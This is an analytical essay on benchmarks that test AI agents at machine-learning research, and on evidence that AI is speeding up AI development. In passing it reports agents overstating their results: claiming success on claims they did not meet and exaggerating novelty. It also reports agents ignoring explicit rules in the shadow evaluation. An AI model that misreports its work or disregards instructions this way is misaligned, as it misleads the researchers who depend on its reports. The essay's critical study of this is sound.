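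The best result came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES passed its current state to the language model on about 30% of trials, and the model could override the next proposal. In one trial with a smaller model, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. When the Qwen3.5-27B model controlled 80% of the trials, the hybrid did worse than CMA-ES alone.

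The study covers one small training task, and the newest agents are much stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. The five-minute limit also disadvantages new methods that need longer training to show a benefit.

### What agents changed in AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to distinguish changes in how training is run from changes in how the model learns. They tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, with 290 attempts across 29 configurations. The average score was 0.166, on a scale where the repository's own code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

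| System | Configurations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 0.117 |

In 124 attempts (43%), the result was worse than the original code's. Nineteen of these produced no usable model. But about 60 of the 124 scored at least 0.095, so some may have fallen below the baseline by chance.

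A language model then read the submitted code changes and sorted them into eight overlapping categories. Four concern the run: how long it trains and how often it saves, its numerical settings, which checkpoint it keeps, and how many trainable parameters it adds. The other four concern learning: the loss, the kind of supervision, the rule for updating the model, and the training data. This analysis excluded Kimi K3. Of the remaining 280 submissions, 17 had no change the language model could classify.

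Of the other 263, the 141 that left the learning procedure unchanged averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed it averaged 0.226. The gap of 0.100 is unlikely to be due to chance, given a standard error of 0.022.

Changing the learning procedure still may not have caused the higher scores. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger systems made such changes more often, and those systems might have scored higher anyway. The mix of tasks could also matter. Extra training brings a large gain on the pruning task, while no configuration scored above 0.111 on fine-tuning a model to write code. Leaving out Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, cuts the gap in scores to 0.054. A fairer test would randomly assign agents to change either the settings or the learning procedure on the same tasks.

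The labels are also uncertain. Chi and colleagues do not report checking the language model's classifications against human judgment. They also count new training data as a change in learning, although elsewhere they treat data work as separate from algorithm design.

The most common change, found in about 96% of the submissions, was to how long the run trains or how often it saves. This is partly because the Sokoban instructions require a recipe that uses the long final run. The original Sokoban code trains for only 46 minutes of the twelve hours available, so an agent might beat it just by running the same method for up to 16 times as long.

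#### The effect of reasoning effort

The share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that higher effort mainly makes agents more likely to attempt the changes that improve scores.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Only the three GPT-5.6 models have the lowest setting, and they made 30 attempts at it between them, so the 8% must be two of 25 classified submissions. These three models' average score did rise with each step up in setting, from 0.094 to 0.204, but Sokoban alone accounts for a little over half of that rise.

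Agents also tested and edited more at higher effort. The median GPT-5.6 configuration went from 4 evaluations and 18 edited lines at the lowest setting to 16 evaluations and 246 edited lines at the highest. Higher-effort attempts were also more reliable. Of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model, 12 came from the two lowest settings. More testing and fewer failed attempts could raise scores even if the agents' ideas were no bolder.

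### Three submissions that went beyond the original task

Chi and colleagues describe three notable approaches, from three different tasks. One is the pruning submission that added training to a procedure that normally has none. The agent's first version had a perplexity of 572, more than ten times worse than the original's 53.4. The agent traced the problem to a step that overwrote the input of the model's first layer, so the program was using data from the last layer to choose weights. Its final version had a perplexity of just over 13.

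Another agent built the fast testing program for averaging image classifiers. Testing one combination had taken about 190 seconds, and the agent cut this to 0.38 seconds by loading all the models into the GPU's memory. It then compared five methods on the visible images. A greedy method, which adds models one at a time, reached 70.25% accuracy, compared with 70.20% for weights learned by gradient descent and 68.80% for the plain average.

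Both leading methods already appear in the 2022 paper that introduced these "model soups". The agent contributed the fast testing program, which made it practical to compare the methods. The gain was real, and it came from good engineering with recalled methods.

The most striking approach solved every Sokoban puzzle by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal moves. One of the agents also used DAgger, a long-established technique in which the model plays the game itself and learns the correct move for each position it reaches, so that it can recover from its own mistakes.

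The rules allowed this approach, since the instructions describe reinforcement learning as a reference method that the agent need not keep. The approach also made the task much easier. Reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody can supply the right actions, but a conventional program can supply them in Sokoban. The agents' recipe would have no optimal moves to copy in a task without such a program, like holding a long conversation with a customer.

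Noticing that a solver makes reinforcement learning unnecessary is still good judgment, and a human researcher who needed a Sokoban player would be right to use the solver too.

### Isolating the method in MLS-Bench

MLS-Bench's restricted editing and fixed training settings rule out most such substitutions. An agent can still choose settings that belong to the method itself, such as the learning-rate schedule for an optimizer it designs.

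When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on model size for vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, average scores did not consistently rise. However, some oversized models beat the best human method, and those results would have looked like successful inventions.

| Model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
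| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | | 42.6 |

Revision helped every model, but none matched the human methods overall. When scores were averaged within each of the 12 research areas, however, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in robotics and in optimization and theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat them in three areas, one by only 0.1 points.

Lyu and colleagues also compared prompting agents for scientific innovation with prompting them for engineering improvements. The engineering prompt helped the three weaker models but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's general conclusion that tuning is easier for agents than invention therefore applies mainly to the weaker models.

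#### More search, more choice of experiments and more context

On simple tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's best score rose when it made many independent proposals or had more rounds of testing, but the gains soon levelled off. On a complex deep-learning task, neither approach beat the best human method.

Another experiment tested how well agents choose their own experiments. On five language-model pretraining tasks, an agent normally gets three full training runs with a model of 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues converted the first two runs into a computing allowance that the agent could divide among models of four sizes. They measured the cost of a run as

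$$C = N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The smallest model has 51 million parameters, so the same allowance could pay for about 13 runs of that model on the same amount of text.

Researchers often use small models in this way to screen ideas before an expensive run. The extra freedom generally lowered the agents' final scores. GPT-5.4 was the only model to improve, and it used little of the allowance, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much more of it and did worse. The result suggests that these agents had trouble choosing informative experiments, but five tasks are too few to rank the models on this skill.

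The modest gains from extra context, mentioned earlier, also suggest that these models were limited more by their ability to turn known ideas into useful experiments than by a lack of ideas.

### Recalling published solutions

A language model may have read the solution to a task during training, a problem known as contamination. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) suspected something similar in one of the seven research-competition tasks in *MLRC-BENCH*. GPT-4o closed 47.5% of the gap between the starter code and the best human entry on a rainfall-prediction task, probably because similar solutions are easy to find online. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap on average across all seven tasks.

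Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 conferences for ResearchGym because the models they tested had probably finished training before the papers came out. They also limited web searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked addresses related to the five papers. However, papers often circulate months before a conference. A model trained in 2026 may have read all five, and the web restrictions would not stop it from recalling them.

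MLS-Bench has a more durable safeguard. It gives the agent the strongest method Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, so recalling that method gives no advantage. They also disabled web search in the main experiments. An agent could still remember a better method that was missing from the baselines because its code didn't work or it appeared later.

FrontierCS 2 offers similar protection, since a copy of the deleted code doesn't beat the original. An agent that remembers the code can still save time by starting from it and spending its five hours on improvements. The score doesn't measure how much this helped.

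None of these safeguards is meant to exclude all known methods, which would be strange, since human researchers use known methods constantly. Whether an agent recalled its method matters most when someone treats its win as evidence that it can invent new ones.

### Repeated and recombined ideas

Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the central ideas in ResearchGym runs and found little variety within each task. In the category-learning task, near-identical methods had different names: SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA.

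The same thing happened in other tasks. All the agents' methods for matching images with text were designed to make the model's matches more confident. Four of their five methods for explaining time-series predictions were variants of integrated gradients, including the one that beat the withheld method. In the materials-science task, agents wrote rules to keep chemical terms intact, whereas the human researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them.

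The prompt encouraged agents to search the literature, but they rarely drew ideas from it. They often settled early on an approach close to the baselines in the repository. Garikaparthi and colleagues did not give human researchers the same repositories, so it's unclear whether people starting from the same code would also stay close to the baselines.

Experts who examined MLS-Bench submissions similarly found that agents usually recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. Few components were actually new, and the agents usually didn't explain why those should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to exaggerate how new they were, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to tune carefully instead.

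Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each baseline. They used the similarities $s_i$ to average the baselines' scores $\beta_i$:

$$q = \frac{\sum_i s_i\beta_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

A high $q$ means the submission mostly resembles strong baselines. Submissions with a higher $q$ tended to score higher, and the relationship was clearest for the three weaker models. This fits the experts' account, but the relationship is partly built into the measure, because a small edit to a good method usually leaves it good, whether or not the edit contains a new idea.

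### Judging ideas without running them

Because experiments are slow, some researchers use language models to judge ideas instead. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rate the innovativeness of agents' solutions from 1 to 5. The ratings had almost no correlation with measured performance (−0.06).

The study shows that a high novelty rating can't replace an experiment, but new ideas may still be useful. The model may be poor at recognizing innovation, or the agents may have implemented good ideas badly. Giving GPT-4o ideas from successful human entries lowered its average from 5.4% to 3.5% of the gap, which resembles ResearchGym's result with hints.

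Newer models are still unreliable judges of proposed changes. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could predict if a change would improve a solution, leave it equally good or make it worse. Gemini was right 46.6% of the time, while a smaller model trained on the results of past experiments was right 63.3% of the time.

The comparison puts Gemini at a disadvantage, however, because about two-thirds of the test cases are ones whose detailed outcome it had failed to predict in eight earlier attempts. A more practical test is whether screening leads to better solutions. Bai and colleagues tested this on the 30-task version of MLS-Bench, with Gemini proposing the ideas. Using a trained judge to choose which ideas to run raised the average score from 38.8 to 41.5, while using Gemini as the judge raised it only to 39.9.

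### An original idea that earned no extra credit

A benchmark can measure results accurately and still fail to identify the most interesting submission. One example is Muse Wonder 1.0's submission to the FrontierCS 2 task on private lookups, which used two checksums. A run passes if every lookup is correct and the new code sends less data, takes less time and uses less client memory than the original.

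In the original system, the server divides the database into groups and sends one extra value for each group with every reply. The client needs only one of these values to update its stored summary of the database. It can't ask for that value alone, because the request would reveal where its previous lookup went.

Muse Wonder 1.0 noticed that the client already has its own copy of these values and knows the only two groups, $a$ and $b$, where its copy might be wrong. Two checksums are enough to correct them. In the standard form of this technique, the server sends a plain sum of all its values and a weighted sum. The client subtracts the same sums for its own copy, which leaves

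$$\Delta P = d_a+d_b, \qquad \Delta Q = w_a d_a+w_b d_b$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the errors in the two groups and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their known, different weights. With two equations and two unknowns, the client can solve for the error it needs:

$$d_a = \frac{\Delta Q-w_b\Delta P}{w_a-w_b}$$

In ordinary arithmetic, if the weights are 2 and 7 and the differences are $\Delta P=8$ and $\Delta Q=41$, then $d_a=3$ and $d_b=5$. Real systems use arithmetic that keeps the numbers small, but the principle is the same. The server always sends both sums, so it learns nothing about which groups the client cares about.

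The checksums come from RAID-6, an old storage technique, but using it here took insight into what the client already knew. That makes it hard to say whether the method was recalled, because a search would easily find the technique but might not find any use of it in private lookups.

The idea earned no extra credit because, as Mang and colleagues point out, a run passes whether it saves a few bytes or far more.

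A new mechanism can also fail, as GPT-6 Astra's narrowly did in the video-generation task. The original method predicts where its estimates will be poor. GPT-6 Astra's method instead measures the error on a small sample every few steps and adjusts the amount of exact computation accordingly. It also corrects a bias that the original method leaves in place.

### The value of tuning

Tuning is legitimate research. A better forecast is equally useful whether it comes from a new architecture or a better learning rate. Tuning also tests other researchers' claims, and an agent that tunes old baselines well could routinely expose the kind of overstated progress that Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found.

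The usual reply is that a new method can help many later projects, while good settings often have to be found again for each one. Chi and colleagues cite Adam, a widely used rule for updating a model during training, which researchers had to invent only once. This is a good reason to care about new methods, especially when asking whether AI can speed up its own development.

A stronger objection is that programs such as TPE, which take little compute, can already tune settings. But they need working code, a list of settings and a sensible range for each, and Ferreira and colleagues had to choose the ranges by hand. An agent in an untidy repository can do that preparation itself, then use TPE for the search.

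Benchmarks could measure both contributions by running a conventional tuner on the original code and reporting its score beside the agent's. In AI4AI-Bench, for example, the tuner could run for the same four hours and use the same development score as the agent.

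## What a high score says about automated research

It is tempting to move from a high score on one of these benchmarks to a claim about research in general. The argument would run roughly like this:

1. Agents can beat published baselines.
2. Beating published baselines is a large part of research.

Conclusion: agents can do a large part of research.

Both premises are partly true. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that an agent that improves a result in a prepared task could do the same in a real project that nobody has prepared.

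### How often agents beat baselines

The first premise was close to false for GPT-5 in ResearchGym, where Garikaparthi and colleagues found that it beat the best older method in 1 of 15 runs. The premise is much closer to true for Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 58% of its runs in FrontierCS 2. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing these figures doesn't measure progress directly, but FrontierCS 2 has the higher bar because it compares agents with the paper's own method instead of the best older one.

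In AI4AI-Bench, 43% of attempts did worse than the original code, and no model in MLS-Bench matched the best human methods overall. A fair claim is that the best agents now beat a strong baseline about half the time when a program can measure the result within a few hours.

### How much of research this is

Mang and colleagues state the second premise for computer science as a remark about how researchers work, but they don't estimate the share. "A large part" could refer to papers, working hours or progress, and these may differ a lot. For example, researchers in a field might publish hundreds of small gains over a baseline, while most of the field's progress comes from a few papers on new questions.

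OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which GPT-5 did badly in ResearchGym, but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents remain weak at research judgment and at planning experiments, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

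The size of the remaining human share matters because of Amdahl's law. If agents make a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If agents did half of research 100 times faster, research as a whole would go about twice as fast, and if they did 90% of it 100 times faster, it would go about nine times as fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay about a study by the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and others, uses this relationship, known as Amdahl's law, to explain why rapid gains on some tasks might do little for overall progress.

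The benchmarks also supply several things that a researcher normally has to find:

- **The question.** Someone has already decided that a better two-week forecast is worth having. The agent never has to ask whether another project would be a better use of its twelve hours.
- **The metric.** This choice can go badly wrong, as it may have done in the image-generation task, where the best submission tripled a score meant to predict how attractive people find a picture.
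- **The data.** The agent receives a dataset that earlier researchers collected, cleaned and found informative.
- **A working comparison.** The builders chose repositories that run. A researcher whose work builds on a different one may have to repair or rebuild it first.
- **A short feedback loop.** METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that nobody may know how well a training method works on the largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on computing.

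Each ResearchGym task comes from a paper whose authors found a better method, so an improvement certainly exists. This gives agents another advantage over researchers, who can spend six months on a question that has no good answer.

### Continuing a real project

Researchers often ask an assistant to work in a folder full of old drafts on something much smaller than a new result, such as fixing a failed run or adding a table to a half-written paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from such requests in researchers' own sessions with AI agents. The agent gets the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project folder as it was when the researcher made the request. It passes if it meets every item on a hidden checklist.

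GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%. None of the other five models passed more than about 40%. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, has a reported score of 93.0% on a version of PaperBench that grades the agent's code without running it.

Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice. When they also checked whether the work respected earlier decisions and the existing files, the same models passed between 28% and 40%. Some of that drop is unavoidable because a longer checklist gives an agent more chances to fail. But the extra items also revealed differences between models, with two that were 0.4 points apart on the shorter checklist scoring 11.6 points apart on the full one.

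In one task, the agent had to repair a training program. Two attempts both got it running again, with the loss and parameters changing as they should, but one met all 20 checklist items and the other met 16. The weaker repair changed how the program handled coordinates and computed part of its loss, so it no longer followed the method in the project's reference paper. An evaluation based only on the final metric might miss this, and could even score the weaker repair higher.

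A project may also have to establish several claims. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had nine systems carry out a whole study, from reading the literature to writing the paper. They based the study on published work about decoding movement from brain recordings, and fixed ten claims in advance, each with its own success criterion. In the first set of runs, systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but no system met the criteria for more than four. Further attempts at a failed claim rarely met its criterion.

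To test how much help matters, Jiang and colleagues also ran the general-purpose agents one stage at a time, giving them the original paper's outputs from all earlier stages. Overall scores rose in every run. This is fairly direct evidence that prepared inputs make agents look more capable than they are over a whole project, though it comes from one project with language models as judges.

All nine systems did worse at running the experiments than at design and planning. Anthropic describes nearly the opposite pattern in its own models. It considers them as good as skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but much weaker at choosing goals. The two accounts may be compatible, because Jiang and colleagues' brief already contained the research problem and the core idea, so a system could score well on planning without choosing a goal.

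### Two questions from unpublished papers

It is hard to test whether an agent can investigate an open question on its own, because the published answer may be in the model's training data. The Princeton-led team avoided this problem by choosing two unpublished AI papers and asking their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars for model fees and computing, to investigate the questions and write papers. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

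The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model fees unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request an AI review and how long the paper could be.

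The agents' response to criticism may be their most revealing failure. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later raised, so the agents knew about them, but they responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. In a task with a baseline, an agent that gets a bad score can try other approaches until the score improves. These agents had no score to improve, so they had to judge for themselves whether a paper was good enough, and they stopped far too early.

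Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both attempts in a quarter of such experiments. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that Kapoor and Narayanan are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that the team sought collaborators who did not all share it. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea and could not use the feedback. A better scaffold might help with the second problem, and the team plans to test scaffold changes and newer models.

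### Why measurable progress could still be enough

Small gains on measurable tasks can add up to a great deal. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites an estimate that the training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If every improvement had cut the time by 1%, the contest would have needed

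$$\frac{\ln 700}{-\ln 0.99}\approx 652$$

of them. An agent that could keep finding such gains cheaply would be doing valuable research even if none of them contained a new idea.

Human researchers also chase metrics, and they sometimes invent new methods in the process. Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights during training, began in this same contest and is now widely used.

Verifiable problems are not always routine, either. METR lists three problems from well-known collections of open mathematical questions that AI helped to solve in 2026. For one of them, OpenAI's Astra model constructed a non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that finite ones cannot approximate, which answered half of a question on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. Other people can check a finished proof line by line, but a prover has no score to show that it is getting closer. These results are therefore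 strong evidence against the view that agents can only make progress by improving a score, but weaker evidence against the view that they struggle when nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

Scores also go out of date quickly. DeltaML-Bench appeared in August 2026, but it tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. As late as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no new discovery made by a language model.

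#### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

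However, the AI mostly worked as an assistant to human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Benchmarks such as FrontierCS 2 test agents that work alone. An agent could be a superb assistant but still do mediocre research by itself, so METR's finding doesn't confirm that a high benchmark score means an agent can do research autonomously.

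Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they were unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing (METR, 2026). Amdahl's law could reconcile the two figures, since a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would roughly double the overall pace.

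METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

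People who accept the doubling disagree about what it implies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes it as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and sees no clear bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow tasks, such as making models more efficient, but don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found a clear acceleration on several measures of capability but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

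The disagreement is about whether agents will acquire research judgment as they get better at verifiable tasks, or whether a lack of judgment will limit everything else. METR's doubling can't settle this because it comes from measures that leave out most of that judgment.

### Connecting scores to research output

One way to connect the two is to ask what an agent's gain would have cost if people had done the work. METR calls its version of this the expenditure horizon. If $A(B)$ is the improvement an agent achieves with a budget of $B$ dollars and $H(B)$ is what people achieve with the same money, the horizon is the budget $B^*$ at which

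$$A(B^*) = H(B^*)$$

Agents are the better choice for budgets below the point where people overtake them. This comparison works only when agents lead early and then fall behind, as they did in RE-Bench.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. It interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then started six agent runs from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 of work yields a gain of 1.2%, or about one second.

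GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. GPT-5 reached a 49% success rate in DeltaML-Bench, so a model can beat many published baselines and still add nothing to code that people have spent years optimising. However, the two evaluations used different scaffolds, and METR thinks its own was probably inefficient. Its cost estimates are also rough.

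If agents had taken over much of the work of beating baselines, records on well-known optimisation problems should be falling faster. METR collected the history of seven such problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun, file compression and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. By August 2026, progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them. Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, had risen sharply.

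METR finds this somewhat puzzling and considers several explanations, including that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, or that companies may keep their best optimisations secret. Some optimisations have been made public. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. A benchmark would record the 23% speedup, even though the effect on the larger project was much smaller.

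None of this shows how much research output changes with scores on the five benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks' builders reports having measured that. The most convincing experiment would randomly assign agents with known scores to working researchers and compare how much the researchers accomplish, but METR considers even a simple comparison of researchers with and without AI very hard to do accurately. OpenAI already tracks how often agents complete its researchers' tasks, so an easier first step would be for it to run the same agents on FrontierCS 2 and check whether the two success rates rise together from one model to the next.
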